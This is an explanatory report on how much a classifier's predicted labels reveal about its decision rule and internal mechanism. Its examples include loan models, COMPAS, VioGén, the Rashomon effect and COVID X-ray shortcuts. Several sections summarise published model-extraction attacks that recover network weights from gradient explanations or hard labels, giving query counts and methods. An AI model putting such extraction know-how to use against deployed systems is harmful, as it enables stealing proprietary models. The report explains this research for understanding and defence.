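# What predicted labels alone tell people about how a model decides

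## What is a predicted label, and what would count as a model's reasoning?

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into a fixed set of categories. Its input describes one case, such as a loan application, a hotel review or the answers to a police questionnaire. Its output is a predicted label, the category it assigns to that case, such as "refuse", "deceptive" or "high risk". In many institutions, a person such as a loan officer or a judge reads the file, sees the label and decides whether to follow it. People use the phrase "the model's reasoning" for two different things, and whether that person can also learn from the label how the model decides depends on which one is meant.

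### From input to score to label

Classifiers commonly compute a number first, the score, and turn it into a label by comparing it with a cut-off. Take an invented bank whose model has two inputs, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands. It computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 10

and approves the loan if the score is above 0. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 32 gets 100 − 96 − 10 = −6, so the model returns "refuse". An applicant with the same income and a debt of 90 would get −180 and the same word. The officer who sees only the word cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless case.

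The cut-off is chosen separately from the score. The scikit-learn guide *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* compares the two steps to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. By default, the software predicts the positive class when the estimated probability exceeds 0.5, or when a raw score exceeds 0. Doctors who screen for tumours may want a much lower cut-off, because missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary test. In an insurance example, the guide uses a cut-off of around 0.02. Moving the cut-off can change the labels without changing the probabilities. A label therefore combines the model's estimate with somebody's judgement about which mistakes are worse, and nobody can separate the two from the label alone.

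Real tools can reduce far more than two numbers to a label. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool widely used in American criminal justice, uses defendants' answers to 137 questions after arrest. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it scores defendants from 1 to 10 for violent and for general reoffending, then labels scores of 1–4 "Low", 5–7 "Medium" and 8–10 "High". A defendant who scores 5 therefore gets the same label as one who scores 7, but a different label from one who scores 4. The company Equivant owns the tool, and its workings are proprietary.

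### The person who sees the label

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 100 papers on people who decide with a model's help. It treats the prediction as the minimum form of assistance, to which a system can add a measure of uncertainty, an explanation of the prediction, or general information about the model and its training data. With label-only assistance, the person sees the case and, from the model, only the predicted label. Showing only the label is a choice about the display. For example, the content filter in OpenAI's *Moderation* returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm. The documentation recommends the flag for a first pass and the category details for uses such as human review.

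In Spain's VioGén system, a predicted label helps determine what protection a victim of domestic violence receives. A police officer asks the victim a series of questions, and the software turns the answers into a risk level from none to extreme, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The officer then picks a package of protection for that level. Protection ranges from an occasional discreet check at the lowest level to an alarm button or a guard on the house at the highest. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that its source declined to disclose the exact formula. Officers may overrule the level, but officials say officers accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

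That percentage measures reliance, which is how often the final decision follows the model's label. It doesn't show why the two matched, because officers could have reached the same 95% by forming their own view and finding that it agreed with the label or by deferring to the model.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of workers discussing the scores. The workers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. When a score clashed with their own view, they seldom changed their decision. Instead, they said the algorithm lacked context and put too much weight on historical data and certain risk factors. These are theories about how the model decides. They may well be correct, but one family's score doesn't show how the model weighs its inputs, so the workers must have based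 their theories on something else.

### Two meanings of "reasoning"

A model's reasoning can mean its decision function, the full mapping from every possible input to a label. (In scikit-learn, "decision_function" refers only to the score.) For the loan model, the decision function is the complete list of income and debt pairs with the label for each. Someone who has this list can tell that an extra thousand in debt hurts an applicant more than an extra thousand in income helps, and that nothing besides income and debt matters.

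The other meaning is the mechanism, the internal computation that produces the output. Different mechanisms can implement the same decision function. One program could compute the loan score and check whether it is above 0. Another could compute a debt ceiling, (2 × income − 10) / 3, and refuse anyone whose debt reaches it. For an income of 50 the ceiling is 30, so a debt of 32 is too much. A third could look up the answer in an enormous table. All three programs would give every applicant the same answer.

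Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make the same distinction for neural networks. Behavioural study treats the network as a black box and examines input-output pairs from a finite test set. Mechanistic study examines the network's activations (the intermediate values it computes) and its parameters (the learned numbers that produce those values). Two networks can behave the same even though one uses a robust computation and the other a brittle shortcut. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives an exact example with two small networks. Setting the input and reading the output at a fixed delay gives no evidence about which network is which, however many trials are run.

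Describing a model's behaviour and explaining its mechanism are not entirely separate tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) accepts that a model's success at an input-output task leaves open how the model does it, but calls the dichotomy misleading at best, because the search for a mechanism normally starts with a careful description of the behaviour to be explained. An investigator who has not noticed that debt affects the loan decision has little idea what to look for inside the program.

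The neuroscientist David Marr drew an older version of this distinction. He separated the input-output transformation that a system performs from the algorithm that performs it and from the physical implementation of that algorithm. The decision function belongs to Marr's top level and the mechanism to the two below. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) applies these levels to trained networks and finds that, without some interpretation of what the internal values represent, the only "algorithm" anyone can describe is the network's entire run from input to output.

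A complete trace of the arithmetic exists for any network and any input, but it seldom helps as an explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the trace is a formal proof that the network gives that output. For the loan applicant, the trace is one line of sums and is a good explanation, but for a large network it is far too long for anybody to take in. So knowing the mechanism has to mean having a compact account of how the output comes about, in terms of the features or concepts the network learned.

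### The right answer and the model's mistakes

To tell whether the model is right, we need the true rule, the mapping from inputs to correct labels, even if we know the model's decision function and mechanism. In the loan case, the correct label depends on whether the applicant would repay. Model error is the set of cases where the predicted label differs from the correct one. If the applicant with a debt of 32 would have repaid in full, that application belongs to the model error, but the label "refuse" does not show this. The bank may never find out, because it refused the loan and so cannot observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

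These definitions follow *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022), which builds a formal theory on them. The paper calls the true rule the "task decision boundary" and the decision function the "model decision boundary". It also uses "mechanism" differently, to mean the relation between an input and the output, for instance that more education goes with a higher predicted income. A mechanism in this sense is a fact about the decision function, so identifying one doesn't require looking inside the model.

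Error is harder to define for risk levels than for loans. The Star reports that about 8% of the women whom VioGén placed at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, later reported further harm. A low rating doesn't mean no risk, so not all of these cases are strictly mistakes. More troubling, a judicial review of 98 killings of women the system had assessed found that 55 of the victims had been rated at negligible or low risk. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025.

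People in different roles want to know different things about a model. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) uses Marr's levels to sort stakeholders' questions about a system, and Chen and colleagues divide them similarly in their own terms. A loan officer mostly wants the true rule for who will repay. An applicant cares about the decision function and its errors, because both bear on an appeal. An auditor needs to check the decision function and its errors against the law, and a developer looks for errors to change the decision function. Most of these questions don't concern the mechanism. According to Barez and colleagues, mechanistic methods become most necessary when someone has to verify that a capability is absent, uncover aims that don't show in the outputs, or give guarantees for untested inputs.

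### What one label settles

Local understanding is knowing what the model does on one case, and global understanding is knowing its decision function across cases. An officer who sees the label "refuse" for an applicant has a complete local understanding of the model's output. Globally, the label eliminates only the rules that would have approved an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 32. The remaining rules differ widely in their decisions about other applicants.

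| Rule | Income 50, debt 32 | Income 50, debt 28 | Income 100, debt 40 | Income 40, debt 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loan model | refuse | approve | approve | approve |
| Refuse if debt is over 30 | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |
| Refuse if income is under 60 | refuse | refuse | approve | refuse |
| Refuse if debt is over half of income | refuse | refuse | approve | approve |
| Refuse everyone | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

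What the applicant could do to get the loan depends on which rule the bank uses. Under the debt limit of 30, the applicant could get it by paying off 2 thousand of debt. Under the income limit, paying off debt would not help, and the applicant would need to earn 10 thousand more. If the bank refuses everyone, nothing the applicant does would get the loan. The table contains only rules that use income and debt, but a rule based on the applicant's postcode could have produced the same refusal.

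### Tasks people know and tasks they do not

How much a label helps also depends on what the person already knows. In what Lai and colleagues call emulation tasks, the correct answer comes from human judgement. For example, almost any reader can tell whether a document discusses sports, and developers build topic classifiers to imitate that ability. In discovery tasks, the correct answer comes from events outside anyone's judgement, such as whether a released defendant commits another crime. Tasks that require expertise can be of either kind. Deciding whether a heart rate is abnormal is emulation for a doctor, who applies an existing standard, while finding prostate cancer on a scan is discovery even for a specialist. Chen and colleagues treat the two kinds as ends of a spectrum.

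People do not know how to predict reliably who will reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid, who showed each of 400 online participants 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants' predictions were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for the risk-assessment tool COMPAS. Some later researchers have questioned what this similarity implies about such tools, but both the participants and COMPAS were wrong more than a third of the time.

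Deceptive hotel reviews are at least as hard to detect. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), three people judged 160 reviews, some genuine and some invented for the study. Two of the three had results statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and all three tended to believe the reviews. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports that human accuracy on this collection and its later extension was 57% for positive reviews and 61% for negative ones. Automated classifiers did better on both.

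A reader can tell that the label "sports" is wrong on an article about a central bank, but cannot check the label "deceptive" on a hotel review in the same way. A loan officer has the same problem with a predicted label, since next year's repayments are not yet known. Labels can therefore help people most on the tasks where they are least able to catch a wrong one.

This report therefore examines a limited claim, that someone who sees only a predicted label learns the model's output for one case, but little about the decision function and almost nothing about the mechanism. The label can still be useful. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people judged hotel reviews more accurately when they were shown predicted labels, which could happen without any insight into the model. Suppose an officer's own judgement is right 60% of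 the time and the bank's model is right 80% of the time. By copying every label, the officer gets to 80% without knowing that debt plays any part and without spotting any of the model's mistakes. Deciding better, knowing when the model is wrong and understanding the model are separate achievements. A colleague who has memorised the loan formula, for instance, understands the model well enough to predict every label, but may still have no idea whether the applicant with a debt of 32 would have repaid.

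## How much do labels say about the rule that produced them?

Someone who has seen a model label a thousand cases knows more about its decision function than someone who has seen it label one. How much more depends mainly on what the observer assumed beforehand and who picked the cases.

### Bits per label

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A yes-or-no label therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a label with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits. A COMPAS risk label has three possible values, so it carries at most 1.58 bits, while the ten-point score behind it could carry up to 3.32.

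A label carries less if the observer could have guessed it. If the model approves a share p of cases, the average information per label, in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A label carries 1 bit on average when approvals and refusals are equally common. For a bank that approves 90% of applicants, an approval carries only 0.15 bits because approvals are likely. A refusal carries 3.32 bits, but only one applicant in ten is refused. The average is about 0.47 bits per label, so a hundred labels from this bank give at most 47 bits.

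The same quantity limits how much an observer can learn about the rule from a label. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, anyone who knew the rule would know the label in advance. The observer's uncertainty about the label therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about the rule, and seeing the label reduces uncertainty about the rule by exactly that amount. An officer who has read the file and is 99% sure of an approval can expect to learn only 0.08 bits from the label.

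Other kinds of output can carry far more information than a label. Computers often store a score as a 64-bit number, for example. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) lists five kinds of output, from the bare label to the full set of raw scores. It rates the bare label as the hardest to work with for anyone trying to copy the model, because with two classes each query yields only one bit.

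### Counting the rules that fit

To see how many labels it takes to identify a rule, suppose a bank asks applicants whether they have a steady job, own a home, have savings and have borrowed before. The four yes-or-no answers make 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles. A rule assigns "approve" or "refuse" to each profile, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules.

An observer who assumes nothing about the rule can't generalise from the profiles they have seen to the ones they haven't, so they need all 16 labels, one for each profile. Each label halves the number of rules that remain, but it settles only one profile. After 15 labels, two rules remain, one that approves the last profile and one that refuses it, and the observer can only guess between them.

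The numbers of profiles and possible rules grow quickly as questions are added. Ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 profiles, and the number of possible rules has 309 digits. Even if each of COMPAS's 137 questions had only two possible answers, there would be about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ profiles, so no court could see more than a tiny fraction of them.

Now suppose the observer knows that a single answer decides the label, but doesn't know which answer it is or whether "yes" helps or hurts. That leaves 4 × 2 = 8 possible rules, and the labels of three well-chosen people are enough to tell the rules apart. Ana answers "no" to all four questions. Ben has only a job and a home, and Carla has only a job and savings.

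| The bank approves applicants who | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| have a job | refuse | approve | approve |
| own a home | refuse | approve | refuse |
| have savings | refuse | refuse | approve |
| have borrowed before | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| have no job | approve | refuse | refuse |
| own no home | approve | refuse | approve |
| have no savings | approve | approve | refuse |
| have never borrowed | approve | approve | approve |

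No two rows are the same, so if the bank refuses Ana, approves Ben and refuses Carla, it must be lending to home owners. The observer can now predict the label for all 16 profiles. Picking one rule out of 65,536 takes 16 bits, of which 3 came from the labels and 13 from the assumption.

The labels don't show whether the assumption was right. A bank that requires both a job and a home would also refuse Ana, approve Ben and refuse Carla. The observer would conclude that only the home matters and wrongly expect the bank to approve the four profiles with a home but no job. Of the 65,536 possible rules, 8,192 fit these three labels, and the observer ruled out 8,191 of them without evidence. The child welfare workers in Wildeman's transcripts may have made up for missing evidence in a similar way, using what they already believed about algorithms and families.

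Counting the possible rules gives only a minimum for the number of labels needed to identify one. Suppose the bank uses a checklist, approving an applicant only if certain questions have the required answers. Each of the four questions can require "yes", require "no" or be irrelevant, which makes 3⁴ = 81 rules. Seven labels could separate 81 rules, since 2⁷ = 128. But the checklist might specify all four answers, so that the bank approves only one profile out of 16. An observer looking for that profile will mostly see refusals, and a refusal carries little information when it was 15 times as likely as an approval. In the worst case, identifying the checklist takes 15 labels, nearly as many as with no assumption about the rule.

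The standard measure in learning theory of how much freedom an assumption leaves is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that a family of rules can label in every possible way. The eight one-answer rules can label Ana, Ben and Carla in all eight ways, so that family has a VC dimension of 3, while the family of all 65,536 rules has a VC dimension of 16. A cut-off on income has a VC dimension of only 1, because no cut-off can approve a poorer applicant while refusing a richer one. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters. When cases arrive at random, the number of labels needed to guarantee a given low error rate grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. An observer therefore needs few labels if they can safely assume a simple kind of rule, but may otherwise need more than anyone will ever see.

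### Chosen cases and arriving cases

How much labels reveal about a rule also depends heavily on who picks the cases. A label query means submitting an input to a model and observing the label it returns. Suppose a bank looks only at income, which takes 1,000 ordered values, and approves everyone at or above a cut-off. An observer who can submit invented applicants can search for the cut-off, starting at value 500. An approval means that the cut-off is no higher than 500 and a refusal means that it is higher, so either answer eliminates about half the possibilities. Each later query tests the middle of the remaining range. Ten queries are enough, because ten halvings can separate 1,024 possibilities.

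An observer who has to wait for applicants learns far more slowly. Suppose applicants arrive at random, with every income equally likely. After n arrivals, the observer knows that the cut-off lies between the highest refused income and the lowest approved one, each typically about 1/n of the range away from it. If the cut-off is near the middle, ten arrivals leave about 180 of the 1,000 values in doubt, a hundred leave about 20, and a thousand leave about 2. The observer needs about 3,000 applicants for a 90% chance of locating the cut-off exactly.

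This is because most arriving labels are predictable. After a hundred arrivals, the observer already knows what the bank will do with all but about 2% of new applicants, and so learns nothing from the labels of the rest. An observer who chooses the cases asks each time about the one they are least certain of, and learns close to a full bit from each label.

People who make decisions with a model's help usually don't choose which cases they see. A loan officer sees whoever has applied, and a police officer using VioGén assesses whoever has come forward. The features of real cases also tend to occur together in ways that those of random cases don't. If the people in a town who have steady jobs are the same people who own homes, a bank that looks only at jobs will give each applicant the same label as a bank that looks only at homes. Labels for another ten thousand applicants from that town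 wouldn't show which rule a bank uses, but the label for one invented applicant with a job and no home would.

One advantage of arriving cases is that the observer learns about the kinds that come up most often. Someone who has never seen an applicant who has a job but owns no home can still predict almost every label in that town. That gap in knowledge matters when the bank opens a branch elsewhere, or when an auditor asks how the bank treats renters.

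### What a score or a gradient would add

An observer can learn a rule much faster from scores than from labels alone. The earlier loan model, for example, computes its score as 2 × income − 3 × debt − 10. An observer who knows that the formula is a weighted sum, but not the three numbers in it, needs only three scores to find them. An applicant with no income and no debt would score −10, which is the constant. Raising income to 1 would change the score to −8, so the weight on income is 2, and raising debt to 1 instead would change it to −13, so the weight on debt is −3.

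With label queries alone, the observer could hold income at 50 and search for the debt at which approvals stop, then do the same at an income of 80. If debt can take 1,000 values, each search takes ten labels. The two ceilings, 30 and 50, fix the line between approval and refusal to within rounding. The observer therefore needs about 20 labels to find the line, whereas three scores would give the formula itself. Labels can't identify the formula, because 4 × income − 6 × debt − 20 would give each person the same label as the model's formula does.

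A gradient gives even more information about the rule. It lists how fast the score changes as each input changes. For the loan model it is (2, −3) for every applicant, so a single gradient reveals both weights. This matters because many explanations of image classifiers, known as saliency maps, are gradients or processed versions of them.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied a neural network with d inputs and one layer of h hidden neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on only if it is positive. Such a network has dh + h parameters. An ordinary query returns one number, so determining the network takes at least on the order of dh queries. A gradient query returns d numbers, one for each input. They proved that on the order of h log h gradient queries are enough, however many inputs the network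 has, provided that no neuron's weights are a combination of the other neurons' weights. For an image with 784 pixels, that is several hundred times fewer queries, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

The experiments compared copies trained to match the original's outputs with copies trained to match both its outputs and its gradients. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, copying the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries, compared with 10,000 ordinary ones. For two larger networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. These figures measure how often the copy classified images correctly, which can differ from how often it agreed with the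 original.

The gap between gradients and true labels is probably wider than the published hundredfold. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, describes the 1,000 ordinary queries in this work as label queries. But each query returned the value of the function, such as a probability, which carries more information than the winning class alone.

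The choice of inputs also mattered in these experiments. When Milli and colleagues queried the MNIST network with random noise instead of digits, the copy reached only 71% accuracy after 10,000 ordinary queries, but 84% after 10 gradient queries.

These results are eight years old, and later research has mostly confirmed that explanations make copying a model easier, though by very different amounts. One later method in the review by Oksuz and colleagues used gradient explanations to reach about 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, while a method without explanations took 20 million. But explanations that weight individual pixels were too uninformative to help one attack on image models. The review also warns that many studies change the copying method along with the type of output, so the explanations can't account for all of the improvement. A single explanation may also require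 the server to run the model many times, so counting it as one query can be misleading.

### Recovering networks from labels alone

Each label reveals little, but an observer who can keep submitting inputs can in principle collect enough labels to identify even a neural network. Cryptographers have been demonstrating this since 2024. They treat the network's parameters like a secret key and label queries like attempts to break a cipher.

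Earlier attacks of this kind relied on raw scores, and the researchers behind them regarded showing only the label as a defence. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, broke that defence for very small networks. The networks had at most four hidden neurons, though some had around 100,000 parameters because each neuron took in thousands of inputs. The number of queries roughly doubles with every extra neuron, so the method couldn't extract networks with many more neurons.

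Their smallest image classifier had 1,573 parameters and distinguished pairs of handwritten digits, such as 0 and 1. At 64 bits per parameter, it contains about 100,000 bits, so recovering it in full would take at least that many yes-or-no labels. The attack used about 1.3 million, and at its more precise setting it recovered every parameter to within about 0.00013, apart from rescaling.

Carlini and colleagues then found a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it. They applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons. This is by far the largest network in this line of work, but they did not recover it from labels alone. To save time, they computed some quantities from the network's internals, skipped the slow step of sorting the collected data by neuron, and assumed when attacking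 each layer that they had recovered the earlier layers perfectly.

In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated that the original method's slow sorting step would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, for the first layer of a network of the same shape. Their method took about six hours for that layer, although they too used the network's internals to collect the data. Using labels alone, they recovered the convolutional part of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, but not the layers that follow it.

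Whether the number of queries is really polynomial is also in dispute. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, point out that the method must find inputs where each neuron switches between active and inactive. In 20-layer networks they trained on images, some neurons in the deeper layers were active for almost every input. The chance of finding an input that switches one of these neurons off fell exponentially with depth, so the number of queries needed rises exponentially. If a neuron never switches off, no number of queries is enough. Missing even one such neuron introduces errors into the layers after it. Their partial remedy infers the combined effect of these neurons from the next layer. The resulting copy matches the original as long as these neurons stay active.

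Ito, Miura and Todo achieved the first complete recovery of trained deep networks from labels alone in September 2026 (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). They copied networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, recovering every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The copies gave the same label as the originals on between 98.5% and 100% of 100,000 test inputs, but these were random noise rather than the digits and clothing items used to train the networks. Around the same time, Carlini's group added a complete demonstration to their paper, but on an artificial network whose weights they had constructed to make recovery easier.

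| Source | Network | Label queries | Time at one query per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | 1,573 parameters, 2 hidden neurons | 1.3 million | 15 days |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | 100,489 parameters, 4 hidden neurons, untrained | 107 million | 3.4 years |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Convolutional part of LeNet-5 | 2.1 billion | 66 years |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 4 hidden layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | 169 years |
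| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | 106 billion | about 3,300 years |

All of these networks are tiny by current standards. The one with four hidden layers has about 13,500 parameters, and the attack used nearly 400,000 labels per parameter. It used most of its queries to find places where the boundary between two labels bends, because each bend marks a point where a neuron switches on or off.

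Even when labels are enough to recover the decision rule perfectly, they cannot determine the scores behind it. Ito and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every class's score, or multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, changes no label.

The attacks also assume that the attacker already knows the type of network, the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, and they use the labels to find the weights. The labels determine the model's decision function but not the mechanism that computes it. If a giant lookup table had returned the same labels, the attack would have produced the same weights, even though there was no network.

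### Why this doesn't help a person at work

A loan officer who handles 20 applications a day sees about 5,000 labels a year, and would need about 260 years to see as many as the attack on the 1,573-parameter network used. The comparison is a little unfair because the attackers wanted a nearly exact copy, while an officer might be content with a rough idea of the rule. A rough idea takes far fewer labels, as in the loan line example, but only if the officer has correctly guessed what kind of rule it is.

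The choice of inputs is a bigger obstacle than the number of labels. The attackers chose every input in light of the answers so far, and they could submit any list of numbers, including images of pure static. The 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues located the boundary between two labels to within 10⁻¹² or less by submitting almost identical inputs. Applicants don't come in such closely matched pairs, and an officer may go a whole career without seeing two who differ in only one respect.

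The attacks also work only if the model stays the same throughout. A bank may retrain its model every year or move the cut-off when money is tight, and labels from before and after the change come from different rules. An officer who doesn't know about the change will try to fit one rule to both sets of labels.

Finally, a computer combines the labels in these attacks, and the result is another network. Whoever holds the copy can run it on any applicant, but its thousands of weights are no easier to read than the original's. Finding out how well people can work out a rule from labels in their heads requires separate experiments.

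A developer or an auditor with access to the model can submit any inputs they like. The officer could do the same if the bank provided a way to change one entry in a file and run it again. For the refused applicant with a debt of 32, the officer could try a few smaller debts and find that the ceiling is 30. The officer would still see only predicted labels, but would learn something about the rule in a few minutes that years of arriving cases might never have shown.

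## Can two models give the same labels for different reasons?

Two models can give the same labels on every case seen so far and still follow different rules, so they may label a new case differently. They can also compute their labels in different ways yet agree on every possible input, and then comparing their labels can't reveal the difference.

### A debt rule and a postcode rule

Suppose a town has two postcodes, 4100 and 4200. One bank refuses applicants whose debt is over 30 thousand. Another ignores debt and refuses applicants from 4100. Seven people apply to both banks.

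| Applicant | Postcode | Debt | Debt rule | Postcode rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4100 | 45 | refuse | refuse |
| 2 | 4100 | 38 | refuse | refuse |
| 3 | 4100 | 52 | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | 4200 | 12 | approve | approve |
| 5 | 4200 | 25 | approve | approve |
| 6 | 4200 | 8 | approve | approve |
| 7 | 4100 | 15 | approve | refuse |

An observer can't tell from the first six applicants which of the two rules a bank uses, because the applicants with large debts are the same ones who live in 4100. The seventh lives in 4100 but owes little, so the two rules give different decisions. If the bank refuses this person, the observer can eliminate the debt rule, but the bank might still be refusing anyone who has a large debt or lives in 4100. To check that, the observer needs an eighth applicant who has a large debt and lives in 4200.

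The observer's problem also arises in training. If applicants 1 to 3 failed to repay and applicants 4 to 6 repaid, both rules predict all six outcomes correctly, so the data favours neither. Which rule the model learns then depends on the type of model and on chance, such as the random numbers that a neural network starts from.

Testing on more applicants from the same source may not help. D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2022 that one training process can produce models that do equally well on cases kept back from training but behave differently in stress tests. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) builds on this result and formalises the smallest change to an observed situation that makes two candidate models disagree. For the two banks, changing the postcode in the first applicant's file is enough to produce a disagreement.

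### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

On real data, the competing rules are seldom perfect, but many can be equally good. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses describe the same events very differently. A statistician who wants to predict an outcome from the best five of 30 variables has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and many usually have nearly the same error. Each suggests that a different set of variables matters. Breiman also trained one small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

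Such models can give the same person different labels, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give an extreme example with 100 cases, 25 for each combination of two features. The correct label is positive when exactly one of the features is present. A rule that adds up weighted features can get at most three of the four groups right, and the group it gets wrong can be any of the four. So there are four possible sets of predictions that are 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 of the 100 cases, and all four never agree on a case.

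The accuracy of two models limits how often they can disagree. They can give opposite yes-or-no labels only if one of them is wrong, so two models that are each wrong on 25% of cases can disagree on at most 50%, and two that are each wrong on 1% can disagree on at most 2%. But this limit applies only to the kind of cases used to measure accuracy. For example, the debt rule and the postcode rule both labelled six applicants correctly but disagreed about the seventh.

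Models that predict reoffending with similar accuracy can still label many people differently. Marx and colleagues fitted their own models to a public dataset of defendants whom COMPAS had scored. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave over 17% of people the opposite label. For 44% of people, the label depended on which of the competing models was used.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical imaging task and network design. The networks in each group differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. The share of cases that the 50 networks did not all label the same way ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. One differing label is enough for a case to count, so two networks picked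 at random would disagree far less often. Statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy within the groups, except for two networks in one group. For the ultrasounds, this is weak evidence of equal quality, because the dataset was small and measured accuracy in one group varied by up to 16%.

Singh and Castillo (2026) found much less disagreement in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a study of prisons in Catalonia. They built 78 scoring rules from inmates' records and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two rules picked at random gave the same person the same label 91% of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, and most of the rest had scores close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that their restrictions on the rules may have helped reduce disagreement. For example, a sign of rehabilitation could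 never raise the risk score, a condition earlier studies had not imposed.

All 78 rules would give the same label to about 70% of inmates, even though they put very different weights on the same features. The labels for those inmates therefore give no clue to which rule is in use. The agreement is good for inmates, since fewer of them depend on an arbitrary choice of model.

Two models can agree on every label and still estimate different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two models that give identical yes-or-no labels to 400 examples, but for one example, one model estimates the risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A doctor or judge might treat the same case quite differently depending on which estimate they saw.

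### X-ray models that read the wrong part of the picture

A spurious cue is a feature that goes with the correct label in the training data but has no reliable connection to it elsewhere. The postcode in the lending example might be one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data to find out what such networks relied on.

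The networks could easily learn shortcuts because the images of infected patients came from scientific publications and various websites, while the images of uninfected patients came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

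Saliency maps often highlighted the small markers that show which side of the body is left or right, and these differed in style between the two sources. The researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's images. A marker typical of the infected group raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and a marker typical of the other group lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving a patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, apparently because the two groups of patients had been positioned differently.

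DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on better data, in which infected and uninfected patients came from the same Spanish region, but performance again fell on images from elsewhere. Even a good result at a new hospital doesn't prove that a network is using the lungs to decide. The difference in patients' positions appeared in both datasets, so a network could rely on it in both and still get the right labels. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

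Spurious cues are still a problem in medical AI. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, examines models that use images of tumour tissue to infer molecular properties that normally require a laboratory test. These properties tend to occur together with one another and with other features of the cancer, so a model can predict one by detecting another. The University of Warwick reports that accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested the models within a single subgroup, such as high-grade breast cancers. Holding one feature fixed helps separate cues that usually occur together, as did the example of the seventh applicant, who had the postcode without the debt.

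### The same function with different internals

We can tell a debt rule from a postcode rule by testing an applicant they label differently. This doesn't work for programs whose labels match for every applicant, like the earlier loan programs that used a score, a debt ceiling and a lookup table. Neural networks can also produce identical labels through different computations, and the simplest example needs only weighted sums.

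A small network can compute the earlier loan score, 2 × income − 3 × debt − 10, in two steps. First, two hidden units each take a weighted sum of income and debt, then the output combines the units and subtracts 10. Here are three such networks, with the values of their hidden units for the applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 32.

| Network | First unit | Second unit | Output | Values of the units | Score |
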